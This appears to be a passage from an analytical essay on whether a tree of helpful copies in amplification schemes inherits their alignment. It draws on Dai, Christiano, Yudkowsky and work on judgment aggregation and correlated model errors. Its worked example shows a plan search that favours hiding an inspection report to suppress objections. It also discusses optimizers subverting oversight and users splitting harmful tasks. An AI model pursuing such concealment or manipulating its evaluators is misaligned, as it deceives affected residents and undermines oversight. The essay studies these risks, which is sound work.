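So far we have assumed that each copy has a person's ordinary sense of how to help. Wei Dai argues that copies may lose this sense when their tasks are very small.

Christiano wanted tasks to be small for security. Certain messages, such as a clever argument for sabotage, might turn a well-meaning copy against the rest, and showing the same argument to ten copies would not help, because it would turn all ten. He proposes splitting each question so finely that no copy sees a message complex enough to turn it. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ possible questions, which people could test in advance, and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders calculates that this range corresponds to arbitrary phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. He adds that one could record the person's answer to every permitted question and use the table in place of the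 person.

Some skills are lost when no copy sees the whole task. A person who has learned French from many examples may be able to translate a sentence on seeing it, but not to explain how. If the sentence is split among copies, none of them can use this skill. Christiano, who credits the example to Dai, accepts the loss in *Universality and security amplification*. He expects the quality of translation to fall, and says that a tree may eventually have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

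Dai thinks helping is like translating in this respect. When he tries to help someone corrigibly, he builds a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what they mean. Then he looks for a course of action that balances the request against the person's values and, above all, keeps them in control. He could not write down most of the knowledge and judgment this takes, and a copy that sees only a fragment of the task cannot apply them. The tree may therefore end up with literal-minded copies that lack common sense about what the user wants and needs.

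For example, the user might write that she would be glad to see the back of the bridge, meaning she wants to be rid of it. A copy that receives only the words "see the back of the bridge" may recommend a viewpoint on the far bank. Dai adds that someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the copy would not know to ask.

Dai tested the idea on a sentence about a school class, which said that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. This could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined ones in general were. Christiano sketched how the tree could interpret it. One copy divides the sentence in two, others list possible meanings for each half, and others judge which combinations are plausible. This gave him one reading. A fluent reader can see both without any search, but Christiano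 was not sure that the tree could find the other without a very large search for similar phrases. He remained optimistic because he had tried many such tasks and rarely got stuck.

Dai's argument is a problem for the premise as well as the inference. If a literal-minded copy is still trying to help, the premise is true but implies much less than it seemed to. If the copy understands so little of the task that "trying to help" no longer applies to it, the premise is false. The second case becomes more likely as the copy gets closer to a lookup table, or to a person who follows rules without understanding them.

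### Errors of competence and errors of intent

Christiano replied that many of these failures are errors of competence, like the hack of the owner's bank. He expects it to be easier to prevent incorrigible acts, such as hiding a mistake to avoid correction, than to prevent mistakes in general. In *Corrigibility* he argues that an AI does not need an accurate model of a person to predict that she doesn't want it to lie to her, or that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button.

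Christiano also expects mistakes about the user to shrink over time. An agent that knows her preferences only roughly can still tell that she would want it to know them better. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps do not take you off the path as they would on a balance beam. He hopes to start from a simple set of reasoning abilities that never produces incorrigible optimization, and to let the tree get better at understanding users and noticing ambiguity as it grows. The tree could also learn from outside sources, including human experts.

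Dai conceded that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible". He had thought that it required nearly human skill at understanding the user. But he had several answers to the rest:

- If the tree has to learn from outside sources how to help, the small copies contribute little beyond carrying out literal instructions. It is then unclear why one should not train a model on those sources directly.
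- The outside experts create the same dilemma. Long conversations with them could corrupt them, and short ones would not convey what they know.
- An AI that understands users much less well than a typical person does must either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that it would necessarily be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one of the things that make an assistant safe.
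- Some mistakes about a person's values must be so severe that we would no longer say the AI is trying to do what she wants. Dai asked where the line was, and Christiano had no formal definition to offer.

Christiano called Dai's original argument reasonable but not decisive, which seems right. The argument shows that small tasks can remove the knowledge that helping depends on, but not that a tree could never recover it. Christiano's reply covers the copy that misreads "see the back of the bridge", because that copy would do better if it knew more English. But it does not cover "best according to those values", where the copy answers its question correctly and the result is still incorrigible. Christiano himself does not class that case as a mere mistake.

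### Which readings survive

| Each copy is trying to help… | Is it plausible for deep copies? | Does it connect every copy to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| someone or other | yes | no |
| its asker | yes, if tasks are not too small | no, because helping is not transitive |
| the group | yes, if the copy knows about the group | only if the group's goal is to help her |
| the user | only if the copy knows enough to act on her behalf | yes |

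For a copy that sees only its own question, the most natural reading is that it tries to help the asker, and this still describes what well-meaning copies do. But this reading requires only the root to be trying to help the user, and the root often cannot check the answers it receives.

The reading about the group has a different weakness. If each copy is trying to help the group accomplish its goal, the group must already have a goal. But the inference was meant to establish that the group has the goal of helping the user, so we can't assume that in the premise.

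Only the reading about the user puts the same person in the premise and the conclusion. It is a much stronger assumption, and it may still not be enough to make the inference valid. It may also be unclear in practice who "the user" is. In *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), Dai warns that calling such a system "corrigible to the user" is very misleading. He expects a real system to serve a combination of the end user, the developer and even government agencies, and to refuse many of the changes the end user might want.

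## Steps whose purpose no member can see

On the strongest reading of the premise, every copy in the tree is trying to help the user herself. Even then, the tree may work against her if the copies cannot see what their own steps are for.

People can carry out a task together without knowing what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student takes binary numbers from a neighbor, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day the students learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

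Now suppose the students are all honest, and the calculation produces a plan for a bank fraud instead of a translation. Any of them would have refused to help with a fraud, but they would do their sums just as carefully, and their honesty would not change the result.

The stadium is a harder case for the inference than the one-sided text about the bridge, where a copy misunderstood its asker and better communication would have helped. In the stadium, every student does exactly what the step requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) uses a case of this kind as a counterexample. Yudkowsky writes that if good people operate the elements of a Turing machine (a simple, idealized computer) and nobody sees the whole, their goodness "does not pass through to the Turing machine".

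### Searle's room

Yudkowsky's argument builds on John Searle's Chinese Room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, recognizing them only by their shapes. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about a story as well as a native speaker would. If the story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burned, Searle might correctly answer that the man did not eat it. He still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand Chinese, since the computer has nothing that he lacks.

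An objection called the systems reply grants that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, objects that a part's failure to understand does not entail that the whole fails too. He finds the fallacy "even more glaring" in a version where many people do the work together.

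Searle argues that the system does not understand Chinese because the man does not. The inference that the tree is aligned because each copy is aligned has the same form. Yudkowsky calls it the reverse of Searle's argument, apparently because Searle infers that the whole lacks what the part lacks, while this inference credits the whole with a merit of its parts. Anyone who accepts the systems reply believes that the system can understand Chinese even if the man does not, so they cannot assume that the tree is trying to help just because each copy is.

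Yudkowsky's point holds even if Searle is right that nothing in the room understands Chinese. The room still hands out sentences, and the man has no say in what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an observation by the philosopher David Cole that if someone asked the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the answer would not be Searle's. Apart from his industriousness, Searle's character and desires would play no part in producing it. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the man in the room cannot express his own taste in restaurant orders. He could be a vegetarian and hand out an order for pork, or a gentle person and hand out a threat. Even if he memorized the rules, he could write the threat without knowing what it was.

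### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what a large collection of small agents would look like in practice, before training compressed it into a single model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other agents' phone numbers, none of whom has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a term Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

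The argument against the bare inference goes roughly as follows.

1. An agent's alignment applies only to what the agent understands. Someone who wants to help can choose the helpful option only if she can tell which one it is.
2. A very capable tree would understand things that none of its copies understands.
3. The copies' good intentions cannot guide what the tree does with those things.
4. The tree therefore does not inherit alignment from its copies. If it is aligned, there must be some further reason.

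In the first step of the argument, "understands" should mean knowing what an action is for. A nurse who knows nothing about a drug's chemistry can still give it to a patient in order to help him, because she knows what it is for. The students in the stadium do not know what their numbers are for. Read this way, the argument succeeds against the bare inference. It does not show that a tree of copies that do not know what their steps are for will do harm, since the same stadium can produce a translation or a fraud.

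Yudkowsky's main example challenges one possible objection to the second step, that a tree never needs to go beyond what its copies can grasp. The example is Hessian-free optimization, which Martens (2010) adapted to neural networks in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*. The method trains a network using information about how the slope of its error changes, without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

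Yudkowsky imagines copies who start out knowing only arithmetic, get no further than algebra in a day, and then stop. He asks how a tree of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, which he chose because it has no simple everyday equivalent. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if there were one, that person would be very unlikely to think of it.

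In his view, this means the tree must either stay within what a copy can learn in a day, and never make the invention, or make it by having the copies carry out the steps of a more intelligent program they do not understand. The copies would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, and the aims that matter would be the program's rather than theirs.

Yudkowsky was less worried about a civilization of long-lived Christianos, which he thought could do nice things. But he understood that the training method could not collect enough examples if each person had to work for a month, and that the realistic version would start with agents less capable than an average person. He doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

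Nothing outside the tree would correct it either. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, improved by training a network to imitate the results of a longer search, and the rules of Go determined who had won. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A designer trains a second network to jump straight to the result of a long run, then runs that one for longer, and so on. Without an outside measure of winning, this process can get no further than the opinions the first network would eventually reach by itself. Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he did not consider this a strong objection, because he expects people, even people with little time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers.

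### Four copies and eight plans

A small search for a bridge plan shows how an aim that nobody intended can arise. The user asks for the best plan. Each plan specifies a full repair (F) or a patch (P), 8 weeks' notice to residents or 1, and whether the inspection report goes on the town website (W) or in the county archive (C). The tree has already asked one copy how to tell whether residents accept a plan, and it suggested counting letters of objection. Another copy, asked how to compare plans, suggested adding the number of letters to the cost. A third shortened the plans to codes to save time.

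Four more copies then do the search, and each follows one rule.

- Copy 1 writes down the next code on the list.
- Copy 2 looks up the cost, which is 40 points for F and 10 for P.
- Copy 3 looks up the code in a table of expected letters, which another part of the tree compiled from past projects, and gives one point per letter.
- Copy 4 adds the two numbers, keeps the plan if its total is the lowest so far, and sends the last survivor to the root.

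| Code | Work | Notice | Report | Cost | Letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F8W | full repair | 8 weeks | website | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| F1W | full repair | 1 week | website | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| F8C | full repair | 8 weeks | archive | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| F1C | full repair | 1 week | archive | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| P8W | patch | 8 weeks | website | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| P1W | patch | 1 week | website | 10 | 40 | 50 |
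| P8C | patch | 8 weeks | archive | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| P1C | patch | 1 week | archive | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Residents write the most letters when they read about the cracks and learn that the town will only patch them, and very few when they have not seen the report. So the search selects P1C, in which the town patches a cracked bridge, gives a week's notice, and puts the report where hardly anyone will look.

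No copy was trying to hide the cracks. Copy 3 saw only that P1C was paired with the number 5, and a low number of objections sounds like good news. Counting letters was also a reasonable suggestion, because letters are a fair sign of what people think of a plan when they know the facts. But they stop being one when the search can also select what people know.

We can check for an aim by changing the circumstances.

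- If the cracks get deeper, so that residents who read the report write twice as many letters about a patch, the search still selects P1C.
- If the law requires 8 weeks' notice, it selects P8C, with a total of 20.
- If a newspaper starts to print everything in the archive, so that the archive hides nothing, it selects the patch with 1 week's notice, with a total of 50.
- Only if the law and the newspaper both intervene does it select the full repair, with a total of 70.

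The advice changes when something gets in the way of keeping residents quiet, but not when the bridge becomes more dangerous. This tree therefore aims to produce a cheap plan with few complaints, not to help the user.

With just three choices per plan, the root could decode P1C and see at once what is wrong with it. But a real construction plan might include three thousand choices. The harm could then be spread over many ordinary-looking lines, and the root would be in much the same position as copy 4.

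### Discretion to break a rule

Telling the copies to depart from their rules whenever the rules would do harm might not prevent this. Yudkowsky thinks it would not help to let the people who operate the machine write a different symbol from the one the rules require, because they do not understand Hessian-free optimization and so cannot tell whether the machine is using it for good or evil.

All four copies want to protect the user and are allowed to, but none has any reason to interfere with this plan in particular. Copy 1 may now skip a code, but "P1C" looks no worse than "F8W". Copy 2 may refuse to look up a cost, but its only grounds would be the letter P. Copy 3 sees 5 letters, and copy 4 sees that 15 is less than 20.

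More generally, suppose that what a copy sees is equally likely in a good search and a bad one. Then any policy it has for interfering will stop good and bad searches at the same rate. If one search in ten is bad and a cautious copy stops 20 percent of all searches, it stops 20 percent of each kind, and one in ten of the remaining searches is still bad.

A slight clue does little to reduce the share of bad searches. If the copy can stop 30 percent of the bad searches while stopping 20 percent of the good ones, the bad share of the rest falls from 10 percent to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.72), or about 9 percent. Many copies with slight clues could do much better if someone collected and compared their suspicions. But copies on separate branches never talk to each other, so this would require a different composition rule as well as more discretion.

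Current AI systems show milder versions of the problem. Shen and colleagues found that agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole task. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions, however, that such studies do not show that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Deceptive users have also split harmful projects into harmless-looking tasks for AI models.

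### Adding capability without harmful optimization

Christiano accepted most of this. He blames misalignment on optimization pressures, which are processes that push a system's behavior toward some result. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he describes a plan to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat.

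In the bridge search, the pressure comes from copy 4's rule of keeping whichever plan has the lowest total, however the plan achieves it. The more plans the tree considers, the more likely it is that the winner reduces the number of letters without making anyone happier. If the root instead asked for a few sensible options and read the reasons for and against each, this pressure would be much weaker, though the copies would be no more well-meaning than before.

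Yudkowsky imagined a tree so large that it ran a clever search for whatever its members would approve of, and he expected this search to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization, and then we're back to square one". He wrote that amplification works only if it can improve capability without such optimization.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there is obviously pressure toward misalignment, since even ordinary people who act for others often serve their own interests. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove that pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He added that human employees are a special case, because evolution gave them their own aims. But he still worried that copies might deliberately use powerful optimization to keep up with competitors and be unable to align it, that ideas might spread among them because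 they are good at spreading, and that a person might occasionally start to reason toward a harmful goal.

If Christiano is right about where misalignment comes from, the copies' helpfulness is weaker evidence than it seemed that the whole system will try to help. Another commenter argued that if a tree's members faithfully carry out a search, their alignment is irrelevant, and what matters is whether search was the right method and whether it scores the results well. The commenter worried that this only moves the alignment problem from the agents to the method of combining them, where it may be just as hard.

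This seems right about copies 1 to 4, whose work a pocket calculator could do. It is less convincing about the copies that chose the method. The one that suggested counting letters had a real question to answer and understood what the answer was for. If it had been more careful, it might have asked what else could make the letters stop. Good intentions can make a difference when a copy both decides something and can see what follows from it. How often that happens in a capable tree depends on how its copies divide the work.

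### How finely thinking can be divided

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and he hoped to settle the matter with experiments on concrete tasks. He expected people to learn to split even a problem like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors", a phrase used in the comments on Yudkowsky's post for people who carry out steps mechanically. In the same comments, he predicted good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, he said progress had been much slower than he had hoped, though reasonable on easier problems.

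The commenter who introduced "human transistors" thought that the time each person has might matter more than the total. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, could match one scientist who thinks for a year. A trillion scientists with ten minutes each seemed much less promising, despite having about ten thousand times as many hours in total. In a week, a scientist might spend a day or two learning what earlier ones had found and use the rest to add to it. Ten minutes is too short to catch up, so each person has to hold a fragment of the knowledge. The commenter feared that the real thinking would then happen in a kind of virtual machine running on these people, and that the people would either recognize it as unsafe and stop, or carry on without knowing what it was doing.

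Christiano replied that people can divide knowledge without losing control of it. If a theory places two constraints on the world, a different copy can be responsible for each. He argued that anything people can state formally can be divided this way, and that intuition mostly helps them reach the same conclusions faster.

Christiano granted that some work is harder to divide. Instead of relying on a flash of insight, a tree might have to try huge numbers of candidate solutions, and one might succeed by fooling whoever evaluates it. A tree might also adopt a theory that predicts well for reasons no copy can explain, and that theory could contain an optimizer with its own aim. But the optimizer would have to work out how to subvert the tree, and he thought other copies could catch it as long as the work of understanding its reasoning could also be divided. He expected this checking to involve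 only easier searches than the one under suspicion, so it would not require an endless series of equally difficult checks.

On this view, the copies do not all need to understand a plan while searching for it, as long as the tree can examine it afterward. In the bridge example, one copy asks why P1C does so well, and another finds that changing the final C to W raises the expected number of letters of objection from 5 to 40. A third looks up what C means. A fourth, asked why people would object less when the report is in the county archive, answers that they would not know about the cracks. Each question takes at most a few minutes, and the answers give the root good reason to reject the plan.

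The same method gets harder as plans get longer. Three thousand choices form about 4.5 million pairs, which a large tree could check one by one, and about 4.5 billion groups of three. If the harm came from twenty choices acting together, there would be around 10⁵¹ groups to check. The copies would then have to understand the plan well enough between them to know which groups to check. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether copies with a day each could do this.

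## Sound judgments that add up to an inconsistent answer

A tree can go wrong even when every copy understands its question, knows what the answer is for and reasons well. Suppose three copies consider whether the town should close the bridge, and each reads different reports. All three accept the rule from the original example that the town should close the bridge if it is unsafe and traffic could cope without it, and otherwise keep it open.

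| | Is it unsafe? | Could traffic cope? | Close the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy 2 | yes | no | no |
| Copy 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each copy's answers are consistent. But if the tree settles every question by majority vote, its answers are that the bridge is unsafe, that traffic could cope, and that the town should keep the bridge open. Together, these answers break the rule that all three copies accept, because different majorities support the rule's two conditions. Copies 1 and 2 think the bridge is unsafe, copies 1 and 3 think traffic could cope, and only copy 1 believes both.

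Legal scholars first described this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave it the more general name "discursive dilemma". It affects estimates as well as yes-or-no judgments. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of their other two estimates. The averages are 103,000 euros, 30 million workers and about 3,016 billion euros, but multiplying the first two gives 3,090 billion. The medians are inconsistent in the same way.

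### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no voting procedure can avoid the problem while meeting all of the following conditions.

- *Universal domain:* the procedure works whatever the members believe, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, are consistent and include everything that follows from them.
- *Anonymity:* it counts every member equally.
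- *Systematicity:* it treats every question in the same way, and the group's answer to a question depends only on how the members answered that question.
- *Collective rationality:* the group's judgments are also complete, are consistent and include everything that follows from them.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more whose questions include two independent claims and whether both are true. The bridge example proves it for three copies. Exactly two copies accept each of the claims "the bridge is unsafe", "traffic could cope" and "these are not both true". A procedure that counts copies equally and treats questions alike must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it accepts none, it doesn't accept the third claim, so completeness requires it to accept the opposite, that the bridge is unsafe and traffic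 could cope. It must then also accept that the bridge is unsafe, which contradicts its accepting none of the three claims.

Giving some copies more votes than others does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem that drops anonymity and lets the procedure treat different questions differently. The theorem still requires the answer to each question to depend only on the votes on that question, and the group to accept whatever its members accept unanimously. For questions connected like those about the bridge, the only procedure that meets these conditions is to adopt one fixed member's judgments every time.

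### Ways out and what they cost

The tree can take votes on the premises alone and derive the conclusion from the results. In the example, it would advise closing the bridge. But this method may give advice that every copy rejects. Suppose closing also requires that the town can afford to widen the detour. Copy 1 doubts only that traffic could cope, copy 2 doubts only that the bridge is unsafe, and copy 3 doubts only that the town can pay. Each would keep the bridge open, but two out of three accept each condition, so the tree advises closing it. Someone also has to decide which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this.

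The tree can instead vote only on the conclusion and keep the bridge open. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains that this procedure leaves the group with no position on the premises. The tree then has no answer if the user asks why she should keep the bridge open or whether a school bus can safely cross it.

Neither procedure is always more accurate. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares them in a model where each judge has a certain chance of being right about each premise. Suppose this chance is 70 percent, the errors are independent and three copies vote. If the bridge is unsafe and traffic could cope, a vote on the premises correctly recommends closing the bridge 61 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so 49 percent of the time. If the bridge is unsafe but traffic could not cope, a vote on the premises correctly recommends keeping it open 83 percent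 of the time, and a vote on the conclusion does so 89 percent of the time.

Another option is to let one copy decide. The result is always consistent, but the other copies' work may be wasted. If copy 3 decides, the tree tells the user that the bridge is safe, although two of the three copies found evidence that it isn't.

List and Pettit also consider requiring more than a simple majority. With three connected questions, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. Three copies would then all have to agree, so in the bridge example the tree would not answer any of the questions.

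Finally, the dilemma disappears if the copies' views are similar enough. Identical copies that read the same reports will normally agree, and a unanimous tree is as consistent as its members. But this kind of agreement makes their votes nearly useless for correcting mistakes.

### When the root's judgment removes the problem

In the simplest tree, the root reads the answers it receives and writes the final answer itself, without a vote, so the advice is as consistent as the root is. One copy still decides, but it doesn't have to ignore the others. The root can ask copies 2 and 3 which reports led them to disagree, then judge using all the evidence.

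The root can do this only for judgments that it considers together. If a fixed procedure takes a vote on each question first, the root may learn only that the bridge is unsafe and traffic could cope. It will then advise closing the bridge without knowing that two of the three copies were against it. If the root asks only whether to close the bridge, the majority answer will be "no". The root therefore selects one of the two procedures by how it divides the question, although it may not know that there was a choice.

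The problem can also return when the user asks several questions on different days and a new tree answers each one. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defense spending, and in September on whether to cut other spending. The three policies may be inconsistent even if each vote reflects the members' views.

The tree could keep a record and make each new answer consistent with the old ones, but then its answers would depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the same three copies vote on the user's first two questions, and the answer to her last question follows from the rule.

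| First two answers, by vote | Last answer, by the rule |
|---|---|
| The bridge is unsafe. Traffic could cope. | Close the bridge. |
| The bridge is unsafe. Keep it open. | Traffic could not cope. |
| Traffic could cope. Keep the bridge open. | The bridge is safe. |

In every row, a majority of the copies rejects the last answer. The user could hear that the bridge is safe or unsafe, depending only on what she asked first. The evidence and the copies' intentions are the same in each case.

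This can leave a tree without a stable aim. Its advice changes when nothing relevant to the user has changed, and different parts of a long answer may work against each other. One part might order trucks off the bridge because it is unsafe, while another leaves the detour out of the budget because the bridge is staying open. List and Pettit doubt that a group could use such judgments to guide its actions. But inconsistency doesn't always have this effect. People also hold inconsistent beliefs, and a friend who contradicts herself may still be trying to help. If a tree looks for contradictions and resolves them in whatever way best suits the user, its advice still adapts to her needs. So it matters whether any copy is assigned to compare the answers.

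### How independent errors accumulate

A consistent tree can still be wrong. Suppose an answer needs 100 steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time, the errors are independent, and a single error makes the answer wrong. The probability that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 percent.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that voting can help. If voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. A majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 98 percent of the time.

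Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to complete a very long chain of steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A small language model received the strategy and the current position, and chose only the next move. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

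If a single attempt is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The probability of getting all 100 steps right would rise from 37 percent to 99.99 percent. The actual system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

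This is strong evidence that dividing work finely does not have to make it unreliable. But every move in the puzzle had one correct answer, and the system could compare votes by checking whether they were identical. The model's errors were also nearly independent. In two tests on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano wants a similar protection against copies that occasionally stop trying to help. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification combines several agents that are probably corrigible into a group that is more reliably corrigible and fails in this way on only one day in a billion.

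If 1.1 billion copies each work for one day, about 1,100 of them will have the urge. The premise that every copy is trying to help is then almost certainly false, even though any one copy is extremely likely to be trying to help. If we replaced each copy with a group that has the lower failure rate, we would expect about one failure in the whole tree.

Christiano's basic procedure works as follows.

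1. Three copies discuss a question, and each proposes an answer.
2. Each copy votes for all the proposals it approves of.
3. The procedure chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each of the three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of being bad. Two or more are bad only about 0.03 percent of the time, and exactly one is bad about 2.9 percent of the time. The group's failure rate therefore depends mostly on how well two good copies can recognize a bad proposal. If they can't recognize one at all, the group picks the bad copy's proposal in a third of these cases and fails about 1 percent of the time overall, the same as a single copy. If it picks the bad proposal in only a tenth of them, it fails about 0.3 percent of the time.

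Voting on plans is harder than voting on moves in a puzzle, because many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose there are 99 good plans for the bridge and one terrible one, and each copy picks a plan at random. If the good copies can't agree, each plan gets one vote and the terrible one is as likely to win as any other. So the copies must be able to agree on one good plan. If the plan involves several decisions, they must also understand it well enough to continue it if its author goes bad halfway through.

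The copies also need similar abilities, since a bad copy that is much cleverer than the other two could talk them into a harmful plan. And discussion takes time that each copy could have spent on the question. Christiano thinks reliability amplification can probably work, but consulting more copies adds new chances of failure, so whether errors shrink or grow from level to level depends on further assumptions.

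### When the copies make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the copies fail on different occasions. If 101 copies always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 60 percent of the time, just like one copy. If three copies go bad on the same occasions, Christiano's procedure fails 1 percent of the time, and the discussion achieves nothing. He worried that a clever argument could make many copies go bad at once.

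Keeping the copies apart does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because of a common cause, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. Suppose the inspection report on the bridge has a 75 percent chance of being fair. Each copy that reads it is right 80 percent of the time if the report is fair and 20 percent of the time if it is misleading, which averages to 65 percent. If the errors of 101 such copies were independent, the majority would almost always be right. But because they all read the same report, the majority is right only about 75 percent of the time, and adding more copies won't improve this.

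Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on a question that most copies get wrong. If each of 101 independent copies is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 98 percent of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such questions in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves, but the model o4-mini never solved it one move at a time, even with a vote on each move.

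When its votes on a move disagreed, it predicted eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions and combined the results. With this method, it solved 76 percent of these puzzles. This suggests that copies can correct each other's mistakes better if they approach a step from different starting points. However, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that having one model use different reasoning strategies across repeated attempts did not improve its voting on competition mathematics.

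A standard formula gives the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts by one model count as 2.6 votes, and 101 attempts would count as only about 3.3.

Errors are correlated even between different models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models how two sentences were logically related, or which of two hypotheses better explained some observations.

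| Source | Models voting | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

On one of Kohli's tests, the majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent if errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Better models may not solve the problem, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors.

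The number of effective votes measures how much an extra vote adds, which is very little when the voters are alike. Copies of one person or model are about as alike as voters can be. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. They warn that the number of effective votes does not predict accuracy. Their three leading models had the fewest effective votes but the most accurate majority on one test, because each was right about 92 percent of the time.

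Still, copies of one model can sometimes correct each other, as they did in the Towers of Hanoi. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from voting among one model's answers. Voting removes occasional slips, because a copy that gets a step wrong once will probably get it right on another attempt, but it does not remove a misunderstanding that every copy shares.

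### Whether error changes the aim

Accumulated error does not by itself give a tree a different aim. If a tree advises keeping the bridge open because one copy in a long chain misread the depth of a crack, it tried to help and failed, like the tree that had only an old inspection report.

Shared errors are easier to mistake for an aim, because they all bias the answer in the same direction. Suppose every copy underestimates the danger of cracks in old steel, because the original person does. The tree will keep recommending that bridges with these cracks stay open, as it would if it were trying to please users who are fond of them. Giving the copies a good textbook chapter on old steel would show whether the cause is error or aim, because only a tree that is trying to help would start to recommend closing the dangerous bridges. Without the chapter, consulting a thousand more copies would only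 make the mistaken advice look better supported.

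## A common aim without coordination

Suppose the copies make no mistakes. Each has exactly the user's aim, knows what every plan is worth to her, and does what is best given what the other copies do. The copies don't vote, so the problem with voting on linked questions doesn't arise. They may still give the user a much worse plan than they could have.

Suppose the town has decided to repair the bridge. The root asks one copy for the construction schedule and another for the traffic plan, and the two copies cannot communicate. Each can plan for a full closure over one summer (A) or for work on one lane at a time over two years (B). The table shows what the combined plan is worth to the user.

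| | Traffic plan A | Traffic plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Schedule B** | 0 | 6 |

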